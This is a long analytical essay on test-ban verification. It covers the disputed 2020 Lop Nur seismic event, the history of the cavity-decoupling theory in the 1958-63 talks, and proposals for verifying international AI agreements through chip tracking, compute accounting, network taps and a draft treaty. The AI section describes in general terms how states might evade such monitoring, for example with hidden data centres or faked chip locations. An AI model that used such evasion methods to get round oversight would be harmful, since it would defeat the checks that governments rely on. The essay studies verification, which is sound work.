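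A single station cannot locate an event precisely. The CTBTO's two published positions are almost 60 km apart, and Osugi puts them more than 100 km from the test site. SWP's *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a study from a Berlin research institute, places the event beneath the test site and interprets the second signal as the cavity collapsing after the explosion. A collapse would happen in the same place as the explosion, so if the published positions are even roughly right, they are evidence against this interpretation. Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* notes that two jolts close together may also be earthquakes.

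SWP's argument about yield is circular. It starts from an American estimate of 10 tons and assumes that a cavity weakened the signal 20 to 40 times, which gives a true yield of 200 to 400 tons. SWP then argues that such a large explosion was probably nuclear, because the experiments the treaty permits are less powerful. But the yield is large only if China used a cavity, which is part of what the Americans have to show. Without one, the yield is about 10 tons, and Soviet engineers set off that much ordinary explosive in Kazakhstan in the 1980s to calibrate seismometers.

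Satellite images have not settled the matter either. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study by Rodgers and Bermudez for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compared images of one tunnel area taken on 26 March and 25 June 2020 and found no significant change. Rodgers and Bermudez called the result inconclusive because China might have tested elsewhere on the site or left nothing visible from above. They also found no event at Lop Nur in public earthquake databases, but they cited only Floyd's first statement and did not discuss the two small events.

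### Why a weak signal proves little

Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. If China muffled a test well, distant stations would record a faint signal or none. They would record the same if China did not test, since a small earthquake or a mine can also produce a faint signal. The signal's faintness is about equally likely in either case, so it should hardly change anyone's opinion.

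The claim that China hid a test would therefore explain why evidence is missing, but the missing evidence does not support the claim. Rodgers and Bermudez write that if the charge is true, China must have worked hard to hide the traces. That inference is fair, but anyone who already believed the charge could draw it from any images that showed no sign of a test.

Some kinds of evidence separate the possible causes better than others.

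| Observation | Hidden nuclear test | Chemical explosion | Small earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint signal | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| P-waves strong compared with shear waves | Expected | Expected | Less likely, but possible at a single station |
| Second signal 12 seconds later | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| No visible change in satellite images | Possible | Possible | Expected |
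| Fresh fission products near the site | Likely, if inspectors search soon afterwards | Not expected | Not expected |

With data from only one station, the wave pattern is weak evidence for an explosion over an earthquake. It does not indicate whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical, and the treaty allows chemical explosions. The United States set off a chemical explosion underground on 30 September 2026 to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). The title of Trevithick (2026), *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, indicates that the experiment imitated a muffled nuclear test. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that China may also have wanted to learn what a muffled explosion looks like.

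Small seismic events are also common in the region. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the CTBTO network's recordings for 21 to 23 June by matching them against signals from earlier events, a method that picks out events too weak for routine processing. He found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June, in an area slightly larger than France that includes Lop Nur. Their timing suggested to him that most came from open-pit mines and other industry. No analyst had reviewed these automatic results, and two active spots lay near the corners of the area, so the rate close to the test site may be much lower.

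It therefore matters how the Americans picked out this event. If analysts searched years of recordings for a signal that looked like an explosion, they were likely to find one by chance. If a source had told them beforehand when China would test, a matching signal would be much harder to dismiss. At Kitov's rate of ten events a day, a small event somewhere in the area is almost certain on any given day, but the chance of one in any given minute is below 1 per cent. Yeaw did not explain whether the Americans had information about a test before they found the signal.

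### The unpublished evidence

American officials may know much more than they have said. In a CNN report that KION carried, a former senior official said the information about the 2020 test had been declassified. According to United24 Media, *The Washington Post* reported in March that intelligence agencies believe China carried out a series of very small tests. Yeaw declined to answer when NPR asked whether the government had intelligence beyond the seismic readings, and governments often have good reason to protect their sources.

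The charge is also physically plausible, since the National Research Council's 2012 committee accepted that a country might hide a test with a yield of a few hundred tons even at a well-monitored site. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, takes the charge seriously, partly because satellite images show new housing and at least one new tunnel at Lop Nur.

Outsiders cannot assess the evidence because they have not seen it, and American analysts have been wrong before. In 1997 they mistook an earthquake in the Kara Sea for a probable Russian test. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, a Polish study dated 17 February 2026, noted that no other government had confirmed the charge against China. In August SWP still called the evidence inconclusive, but it advised Germany to take seriously the possibility that China had tested more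 than once.

Further disclosures could help show whether the event was a nuclear test. SWP says that national stations also recorded it, and their data might locate it and show whether both signals came from one place. Analysts could compare the signal with recordings of earlier Chinese tests. Liang cites a 2020 Livermore report that such comparisons may reveal new explosions of only a few tons at a known test site. The Americans could also show other governments, in confidence, any intelligence that predates the event. A Chinese record of a chemical blast at 9:18 UTC would be evidence against a nuclear test.

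Only radioactive material would directly show that an explosion was nuclear, and Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding any. This is slight evidence against the charge because Soviet underground tests often leaked such material, but a very small test might release too little to reach a distant air sampler.

### Why nobody can inspect the site

In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026), Floyd told the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February that the monitoring network "was never meant to stand alone". The treaty also provides for consultations, confidence-building measures and on-site inspections, which could help settle disputes about events too small for the network to identify. Governments cannot formally use any of these until the treaty is in force, which still requires ratification by nine countries, including the United States and China.

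The United States and China are therefore both helping to keep inspectors out. Many of the senators who rejected the treaty in 1999 worried that monitors would miss small tests, but their vote also blocked the treaty's procedure for investigating suspected tests. Critics of the 1974 threshold treaty had similarly held up the release of Soviet test data by opposing ratification.

Even if the treaty had been in force, inspectors might not have found an answer. The treaty's executive council might not have approved a request for an inspection. Inspectors may search at most 1,000 square kilometres, and a circle of that area is about 36 km across, too small to include both of the locations the CTBTO gave. An inspection in the summer of 2020 would have had the best chance of finding an answer, because the short-lived radioactive gases that inspectors look for had decayed long before DiNanno spoke.

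Governments can still arrange visits voluntarily. According to SWP, the Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to the Nevada test site, but China and Russia declined. In September 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* revealed confidential talks in which Washington had asked China to answer the accusation. Williams (2026) writes in *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* that the talks took place on the margins of meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca.

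By October the two governments were discussing reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) describes the Trump administration as pushing for them, while a source cited in CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) said China had first raised the idea. The source said the two sides had discussed visits to American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. Such visits might build trust, but touring a laboratory would reveal little about what happened near Lop Nur in 2020.

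### The call to resume testing

President Trump had announced on 30 October 2025 that the United States would test its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. DiNanno used the charge against China to help explain that phrase. The charge may also matter legally, because the American moratorium allows a return to testing if another state tests, according to SWP. The Washington Times (2026) reported that DiNanno told Congress in March that the United States was preparing to resume underground tests in response to secret Chinese and Russian ones.

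China calls the accusation a pretext, but it could be true even if it is one. Osugi thinks the accusation's connection to American testing plans is still unclear.

Even a proven Chinese test would not show that the United States should resume testing. The United States has carried out 1,054 tests and China 45, so SWP and CSIS's Rodgers and Bermudez expect that China would learn more than the United States from a new round. How much China could have learned from a single hidden test depends on the yield. According to a 2012 National Research Council study cited by Liang, explosions below 100 tons could help with safety and simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 tons and 1 kt could help improve more advanced designs. The recording alone cannot show which range the 2020 event fell into, if it was a nuclear test.

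If the administration insists on testing, Rodgers and Bermudez suggest an agreement allowing very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, under transparent monitoring. The legal limit would roughly match what the network can detect, much as Eisenhower proposed in 1960. The agreement would also legalize future tests of the kind that the United States accuses China of having hidden.

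## How much of the delay the evasion claims explain

Diplomats began negotiating a complete test ban in 1958, and the resulting 1996 treaty is still not in force. Richards and Zavales conclude that doubts about seismic monitoring "helped strongly to prevent" a complete ban by 1963. Jacobson and Stein, who wrote three years after the limited ban, put more weight on divisions within the American government. Burr and Montford stress the pressure in both countries to keep testing.

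These accounts are hard to compare because doubts about monitoring came from both the earthquake estimates that followed the Hardtack II tests and Albert Latter's cavity theory. The estimates reached the negotiators in January 1959, eleven months before the theory did.

### The case against the claims

In December 1958 the Western delegations proposed that inspectors visit every unidentified event equivalent to 5 kt or more, and a fifth of the smaller ones. According to Jacobson and Stein, the new earthquake estimates raised the likely number of inspections under this rule from 20 to 100 a year worldwide to more than 1,500. Even with the improvements scientists then thought possible, there would have been more than 300 a year.

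The Soviet geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov privately told a British negotiator in early 1959 that Moscow would find it hard to accept unlimited inspections. He suggested a fixed yearly quota, and Harold Macmillan took the idea to Khrushchev in February. The revised estimates therefore helped start the bargaining over numbers that continued until 1963.

The evasion claims also gave opponents of a ban a respectable argument. In April 1959 the Senate unanimously backed the talks in a resolution that called for "an adequate inspection and control system". Its sponsor, Hubert Humphrey, probably wanted to make it harder for Eisenhower to abandon the negotiations. But the resolution did not define "adequate", and people who had always doubted a ban now focused on what it should mean. Frequent hearings by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy kept the difficulty of monitoring underground tests in public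 view, which probably limited what the government felt able to offer.

Jacobson and Stein write that the cavity theory had "done the most to dampen American enthusiasm for a test ban". They had interviewed most of the American scientists involved, including Teller and Bethe, so their judgement deserves weight. But they did not cite their interviews, and readers cannot tell whose enthusiasm they meant.

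### Other reasons for the failure

Eisenhower's government was divided over a test ban before anyone mentioned cavities. The Atomic Energy Commission was the most doubtful, followed by the Defense Department, while the State Department and the president's science advisers were broadly in favour. Eisenhower himself saw little security advantage in a ban and doubted that the Soviet Union would accept reasonable terms. His officials had a complete draft treaty but could not agree to present it, and he did not insist. Kennedy's government presented a complete draft in 1961.

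The United States had also begun the talks by insisting that a lasting ban depend on progress in other areas of disarmament. It dropped this condition just as the Hardtack II data raised new difficulties, and, as Jacobson and Stein put it, "one set of obstacles replaced another".

Many soldiers and weapons scientists wanted to continue testing however good the monitoring was. Thomas Murray, a former Atomic Energy Commission member, complained in 1960 that the 1958 tests had fallen far short of their main objectives. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States could achieve or maintain superiority in all areas of nuclear weapons technology "only through an energetic test program in all environments", according to Burr and Montford. Even a perfect seismic network would not have answered that objection. Jacobson and Stein add that by 1963 both sides seemed to have learned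 most of what they wanted to know from their latest tests, which may have made a limited ban easier to accept.

There is less evidence that doubts about the reliability of existing warheads held up a ban in these years. In his address of 2 March 1962, published by the White House as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy said the country needed the most reliable weapons possible and announced some tests of existing systems. But most of his argument for testing concerned new weapons and missile defences. Reliability became a leading objection to a ban much later, notably in the Senate debate of 1999.

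On the Soviet side, the main obstacle was secrecy. On 30 January 1959, less than four weeks after receiving the new earthquake estimates, Moscow listed the decisions that would need the consent of all three nuclear powers, including any decision to send inspectors. Jacobson and Stein think Moscow would probably have demanded this veto anyway, though the estimates must have made it more reluctant to admit inspectors. The physicist P. M. S. Blackett suggested a military reason for the secrecy, which was that the Soviet Union had fewer missiles than the West and relied on hiding where they were, but many strategists disagreed.

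John Trattner, who covered the talks for Voice of America, said more than four decades later, in an interview published by ADST, that the Russians "never intended" to agree to an effective ban. His certainty is hard to reconcile with the Soviet offer in July 1960 of three inspections a year without a veto. Jacobson and Stein suspect that Moscow might never have accepted inspections on its territory, but they conclude that the United States was too inflexible in its offers to find out.

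Outside events also hurt the talks. By the spring of 1960, the main unsettled points were the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on small tests. On 1 May, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, ending the prospect of an agreement at that month's summit in Paris. France had exploded its first nuclear device in February 1960, and a year later the Soviet negotiator, Semyen Tsarapkin, accused Washington of prolonging the talks so that France could do weapons research for NATO. When Moscow resumed testing in September 1961, it cited the French tests and the crisis over Berlin. Richards and Zavales call both reasons pretexts, while Burr and Montford report that the Soviet military had been pressing Khrushchev to resume testing.

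The Senate's resistance is harder to classify. A third of the senators plus one could block any treaty, and Jacobson and Stein seriously doubt that the Senate would have approved the complete ban Kennedy proposed in 1962, even if Moscow had accepted it. The American official James Goodby recalled that senators were "not all that enthusiastic" about a complete ban anyway. But many senators also distrusted the monitoring, so their resistance was partly a result of the evasion claims.

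### The talks without the cavity theory

Much of what happened in 1959 and 1960 would probably have happened without Latter's theory. In November 1958, before Latter had presented his work to the science advisers, Senator Albert Gore proposed limiting the ban to atmospheric tests. The threshold of magnitude 4.75 in the 1960 American proposal matched the new estimate of what the network could identify, and the inspection quota was a share of the unexplained earthquakes. Neither the threshold nor the quota depended on cavities. The U-2 incident would still have disrupted the talks.

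The cavity theory probably mattered more in 1963. By then American scientists had cut their earthquake estimates, and the government thought stations outside the Soviet Union could do as well as the network proposed in 1958 would have done with posts inside the country. This progress resolved much of the earlier objection but not the cavity argument, because a well-muffled test might leave inspectors no suspicious event to visit.

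Even so, senators would have had other grounds for doubt. In 1962 a panel under Paul Nitze, then an assistant secretary of defense, estimated that the proposed system could detect explosions as small as about 1.5 to 3 kt in tuff and 10 to 20 kt in alluvium. It concluded that the Soviet Union could still study most of the important principles of weapon design with smaller tests. Richards and Zavales mention no allowance for cavities in these figures, though they note that a test in alluvium would probably leave a visible hole at the surface.

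The two sides came closest to agreement early in 1963, when Washington would privately have settled for five or six inspections and Moscow was offering two or three. With less fear of muffled tests, Kennedy might have persuaded the Senate to accept fewer than five. But he would have had only a few months, because Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer by July. Without the cavity theory, a complete ban in 1963 would therefore have been possible but unlikely.

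The years after 1963 are a rough check on this judgement. According to Richards and Zavales, by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted to in 1963, even without the global network proposed at Geneva. Yet the three governments did not reopen talks on a complete ban until 1977. If monitoring had been the main obstacle, they would probably have done so sooner. The check is imperfect because critics still cited cavities, and the Sterling test of 1966 had confirmed that a cavity could muffle a small explosion.

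### What the 1961 tests justified

People who assumed the worst about Soviet intentions had good evidence from 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union broke the moratorium and resumed testing. On 28 August, the American negotiator had offered to extend the proposed treaty to small underground tests in return for more control posts or inspections. The Soviet Union carried out more than 40 tests in two months, including one of 58 megatons. A panel under Hans Bethe found that Soviet designers had made large gains and had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium. American laboratories were poorly prepared, and the government had not even let them buy cable for tests in case this looked like a plan to resume.

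Kennedy promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He argued that the United States could not protect itself by staying ready to test, because good scientists would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never take place. In *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, Kennedy (1963) again ruled out an indefinite moratorium. His refusal to accept such a moratorium closed off the compromise of 1960, which would have combined a treaty on larger tests with a voluntary pause in smaller ones. When Moscow proposed a similar combination in November 1961, the Western governments rejected it.

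The Soviet series was strong evidence against relying on promises, but not of hidden testing. Most of the explosions were in the atmosphere, where other countries could easily detect them. Control posts and inspections designed to catch secret underground tests would not have stopped a government willing to test openly. Yet Kennedy (1962) called inspections of doubtful seismic events the most important part of a control system in *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection*.

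His negotiators also proposed a safeguard that better addressed the danger that had actually occurred. Heads of state would regularly declare that they were not preparing to test, and each side could visit the other's declared test sites a set number of times a year. The Soviet Union rejected the larger plan that included this safeguard.

The demand for certainty also led to more funding for seismology, which only a few dozen institutions in the world practised in 1958. Richards and Zavales credit the new money with turning it into a modern quantitative science, and the new worldwide seismic network helped to support the theory of plate tectonics. Much of the evidence against the early American estimates came from this research. But governments did not have to delay a treaty to get it, because the compromise under discussion in the spring of 1960 would have both stopped the tests and funded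 the research.

### Sincere or tactical?

Teller probably had sincere doubts about the Geneva network and also wanted to defeat it. He had publicly distrusted any test ban since before the network existed, so he did not invent his doubts for that purpose. But when he asked colleagues for ways to evade the network, he hoped to convince the president's science advisers that it was unsatisfactory, whereas a neutral reviewer would also have asked for ways to improve it.

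The 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, so the objection that tests could be hidden in underground cavities did not apply to it. Teller opposed the treaty anyway, and the Joint Chiefs made continued underground testing a condition of their support. Bethe accepted the cavity theory and still wanted a complete ban. Hidden Soviet tests may well have worried Teller and the Joint Chiefs, but their response to the treaty shows that they had other reasons to oppose a complete ban.

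The motives of officials inside the government are harder to establish. Jacobson and Stein write that officials who doubted the wisdom of a ban found demands for a huge control organisation "a convenient way of working against" it, but they don't name any of these officials. In May 1960 a study sponsored by the Defense Department estimated that installing 21 control posts in the Soviet Union would cost $1 billion to $5 billion, under a plan that included large airfields and hired icebreakers. Christian Herter, the secretary of state, was horrified, and within weeks officials had found the estimate inflated and declared the study invalid. The inflated estimate could have been obstruction or just extravagant planning.

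Supporters of a ban had biases too. Jacobson and Stein suspect that the scientists who advised Eisenhower in 1958 were too optimistic about monitoring because they hoped for a more orderly world. With so little data, scientists could honestly give a wide range of answers, and their political preferences could influence which one they chose.

### Caused, contributed or justified

The evidence supports different judgements about different parts of the delay.

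| Outcome | Part played by doubts about monitoring | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Washington reopened the Geneva findings in 1959 | Caused it, mainly through the earthquake estimates | High |
| Expected inspections rose sharply in 1959 | Caused it, through the earthquake estimates | High |
| The three powers agreed no complete ban by 1963 | Contributed substantially; the cavity theory alone probably did not decide the outcome | Medium |
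| Moscow refused inspections | Contributed a little to a refusal that was likely anyway | Low, because nobody fully tested Soviet intentions |
| Teller and the Joint Chiefs opposed a complete ban | Mostly justified a position they also held for other reasons | Medium |
| Governments did not agree a complete ban until 1996 | Contributed, but less as monitoring improved | Medium |

The claims probably did the most harm among people who could have supported a ban, such as State Department officials, science advisers and undecided senators. Committed opponents would have resisted a complete ban anyway, but they could not have blocked a treaty in the Senate without support from members who were unsure whether the United States could detect cheating.

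## Can AI agreements be verified? The proposals and the objections

Doubts about detecting cheating now affect AI too. An interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider pausing its most advanced AI development if the risks became intolerable. Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, published by AI Frontiers, calls this an assurance dilemma, in which rivals could both gain from an agreement but neither can be sure the other will keep it.

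Since 2024, researchers have published several detailed proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement. Most of these researchers think governments could do it, given enough access and some years of preparation. But nobody has yet built or tested much of the equipment.

### What an agreement might limit

The AI models at issue consist of very large sets of numbers called weights. Developers train a model by running data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months, and adjusting the weights as they go. They measure the compute this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. The finished weights are a file that people can copy. Running the trained model is called inference, and releasing it for wide use is called deployment.

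An agreement could limit training, deployment or both. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on national security, gives the example of a fairly mild rule under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute, and carry out those runs only under monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers a deployment rule that would require developers to test whether a new model made it easier to obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unacceptable risk before releasing the model widely. The strictest proposals would ban large training runs altogether.

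Baker and colleagues argue that checking these different rules involves much the same work. Monitors have to establish which models, data and code a developer used, and can then run whatever tests the agreement requires. Three of the researchers work at RAND, where Albert Latter developed the cavity theory.

Monitors could observe several things, and each leaves something open.

| What monitors observe | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
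|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Where computing capacity is, and how much | What the chips are calculating |
| Data centres | Large sites and their growth | Hidden sites, or chips scattered among many small ones |
| Electric power | How hard the chips are working | Whether they are training a model or doing something else |
| Declared workloads | Which models, data and code the developer used | Anything the developer did not declare |
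| Staff | Secret projects and false declarations | Whether the people who know will tell the truth |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, an earlier survey, sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need from the country under suspicion. Some are national technical means, which need little or no access to the country. Others work only if the country admits inspectors or if governments agree on rules for advanced hardware.

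### Following the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart first ask how governments could find out where the chips are. Both were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group concerned with catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They assume that the likely cheater is a well-resourced government, so they give little weight to methods that would stop only a careless company.

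Some proposals rely on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow, so monitors could follow new chips from the factory, whereas a hidden data centre might be hard to find. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, in which many separate data centres work together. Monitors who watched only the largest buildings might miss this kind of training.

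Inspectors could start almost immediately if governments let them in. They would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. A less intrusive method would have each chip report its own location. The chip would exchange signals with servers around the world, and the delay in its replies would show roughly where it was. But each chip would need a secret key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart think this method probably requires better chip security than exists now.

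Governments would have to rely on sales records, compulsory declarations and intelligence to find chips that companies bought before any agreement, and they could not be sure that they had found every chip.

### Checking what the chips do

Once monitors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are used for. One method is compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of its work and monitors check the entries. The aim is to show that the unexplained hours of chip time are too few for a forbidden training run.

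A hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If monitors confirm what the chips did for 6.8 million of those hours, 400,000 remain unexplained, so a forbidden run that needed 5 million chip-hours could not have taken place there that month. But the monitors would also have to add up the unexplained hours from other months and other sites, because small gaps could together be enough for such a run.

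Monitors could check an entry by repeating part of the declared work and comparing the results. They would need the developer's code and data, which are valuable secrets, so they would have to work in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". They also doubt that monitors could distinguish training from other work by power readings alone if a government was trying to disguise the training.

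They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Chips exchange large amounts of data during training, while a model answering questions in text sends and receives very little. Inspectors could therefore allow a group of, say, 128 chips to communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. The group could still serve users but could not usefully join a large distributed training run. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code, and engineers could probably limit the connections with small changes to existing equipment.

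Another idea is to attach a secure processor to each chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, which monitors would compare with the declared work. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. In September 2026 the Carnegie Endowment's Scott Singer still described the science of verification as "nascent" and said it was unclear what was technically possible, in a published discussion titled *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). Amodo writes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building verification tools but needs companies and governments to say which claims they most want to check.

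### Six layers

Baker and colleagues break verification down into four tasks:

- confirming that declared models and their outputs came from the declared training and code;
- confirming that test results are genuine;
- accounting for all the work done in known data centres;
- making sure that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

They propose six kinds of monitoring, which they call layers, and think a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself.

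| Layer | How it would work | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their activity for confidential analysis | Gives the fullest view of what chips do | Unsolved technical problems and suppliers that the other side may not trust |
| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
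| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments measure total use, and secure computers re-run declared work | Can be added to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems and a need for trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through confidential channels | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well people can lie |
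| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, hacking and intercepted communications | A state may be able to do it alone | Adversarial, and hard for other countries to check |

The last three layers are the closest to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. They recommend pilot projects and "red teaming", in which companies or agencies hire people to try to defeat a system before anyone relies on it.

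They describe the layers as "largely independent", which is more convincing for some pairs than for others. A power meter and a whistleblower are unlikely to fail for the same reason. But a government that confined a secret project to a few loyal people would weaken the whistleblower programme and the interviews at once, and would probably make foreign intelligence agencies' work harder too.

Baker and colleagues, who also interviewed 18 experts, found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. This is a reason to fund the research, but a plausible answer may still fail against a determined government. Baker and colleagues add that verification could do harm by exposing secrets, slowing innovation or concentrating power. To reduce these risks, they would monitor only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and would require several parties to approve any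 enforcement action.

### A draft treaty and a joint paper

In November 2025 four researchers at MIRI published a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council.

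The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale.

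The draft would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are widely used AI chips, outside a monitored facility. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, and tamper-resistant devices might later reduce the need for visits. Intelligence agencies and police would look for undeclared chips using supply records, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The United States and China would each be free to gather information independently.

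The draft also restricts some AI research, because better methods can make models more capable without more compute. This is probably the hardest part of the draft to monitor, since research leaves much less physical evidence than a large training run. To detect violations, the draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and similar methods.

Scher and colleagues believed that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it straight away, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist. They also conceded that the treaty would mean giving up the American lead in AI and some benefits, and would risk leaking sensitive information.

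Shih, Song and colleagues are less ambitious in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026). The Safe AI Forum published the paper, which has both Chinese and Western authors, on 24 November. They discuss how to turn general safety commitments into claims specific enough to check, and divide the methods into those based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure, which they regard as complementary. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification technology that both would trust, since each might suspect that a device designed by the other alone was a means of spying.

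| Proposal | What monitors would check | Who would check | Available soon | Needs more work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Location of chips, size of training runs, authenticity of model tests | Governments and international inspectors | Site visits, chip counts, cameras, interviews | Most technical methods, which need years of research |
| Baker and colleagues | Models, data and code in large projects, plus hidden computing | States, with jointly vetted devices and their own intelligence agencies | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence | Chip features, network taps, sensors |
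| Scher and colleagues | Training compute, chips and their use, restricted research | A coalition body, alongside American and Chinese agencies | Inspectors with continuous access | Tamper-resistant devices on chips |
| Shih and colleagues | Specific claims drawn from shared safety commitments | Arrangements the two countries have yet to work out | Varies by method | Joint research, testing and talks with officials and industry |

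### Does software leave enough evidence?

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory doubt that arms control in its current form is ready for AI. They point out that weapons inspectors have been able to rely on physical measurements. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can show in the same way whether an AI model will cause harm.

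Fujimoto and Benz also cite three differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identified in 2023. Private companies rather than governments are developing AI. It is digital, and people can make advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. It is also changing so fast that an agreement might be out of date by the time negotiators finish it.

Scher and colleagues reply that the most advanced training still needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which do leave physical evidence. Their reply applies to rules about the size of training runs. It does not help much with rules about what a model can do or with research that needs few chips, where Fujimoto and Benz's arguments are strongest.

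### Undeclared computing

Even a perfect check of declared data centres would not show whether a country had undeclared ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford University report, lists the unequal burden of proof in verifying a negative claim among the challenges of verification. One discovery can show that a country is cheating, but no single inspection can show that it is hiding nothing. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations advisory brief, concludes that developers' reports about themselves cannot replace outside checks.

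Scher and Thiergart concede that hidden data centres may be hard to detect and that distributed training makes the problem worse. A country that wanted to break a ban would probably avoid the few huge sites where companies now train their models. Monitors might therefore have to cover fairly small data centres, which would make the system more expensive and intrusive.

But monitors do not always have to find the forbidden activity itself. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, just as inspectors of civil nuclear programmes can presume that a country that blocks them is hiding something. This would help monitors who had a specific suspicion, but not those who had no idea where to look.

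### Watching models after training

A large training run uses thousands of chips for months, but the trained model is a file, and each copy can run on far fewer chips. Scher and Thiergart call monitoring inference, the running of trained models, difficult because monitors would have to know about every copy. They think one promising approach is to secure the weights so that they cannot leave a particular data centre, and then to monitor that data centre closely.

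This could work for a new model that its developer had never released, but not for models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, whose weights people can already download. An agreement could restrict what governments and large companies do with such models, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* considers detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices much less promising than checks on data centres. A government that might let inspectors into a commercial data centre is unlikely to let them examine the software in its missiles or drones.

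The Oxford report outlines a scheme for data centres that it presents as workable. Engineers would install narrow-purpose verification hardware and build a jointly verified data centre to analyse the results without revealing private information. This would ease a conflict in all the proposals, since letting inspectors see more may also make it easier for them to steal information.

### No agreed measure of danger

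Even if monitors could prove exactly how much compute a developer had used, they would not know whether the resulting model was dangerous. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verifying a limit on operations, or a score on a safety test, does not show that the rule addresses the real risk. Scher and Thiergart use compute as a stand-in partly because the science of testing models is at an early stage.

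Looking inside the model does not yet solve the problem either. Researchers are trying to turn the calculations inside AI models into concepts people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods cannot yet produce conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept. The British government's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in a letter of 29 November 2026 that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend (quoted in Faisal 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

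The companies themselves have not agreed on a measure. When several AI leaders called in September 2026 for a slower pace of development, Anton Leicht, also of Carnegie, said the industry had yet to define what that meant. A standard could depend on what models can do, how much compute companies use, or how they divide it between running current models and developing new ones. A company might comply with one of these standards while breaking another.

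The example in the War on the Rocks essay works only if neither country expects a small lead to turn into a lasting monopoly. A government that did expect this might think a secret training run worth almost any risk of exposure, and better measurement would not remove that problem. How much monitoring an agreement needs therefore depends partly on what governments believe a lead in AI is worth.

### Less compute for the same result

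A compute limit also weakens over time. Scher and colleagues write that models trained with a given amount of compute become more capable every year as algorithms and data improve. They expect that by the time a treaty took effect, a model trained at their draft's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be more capable, and potentially much more capable, than one trained with the same amount of compute in 2025.

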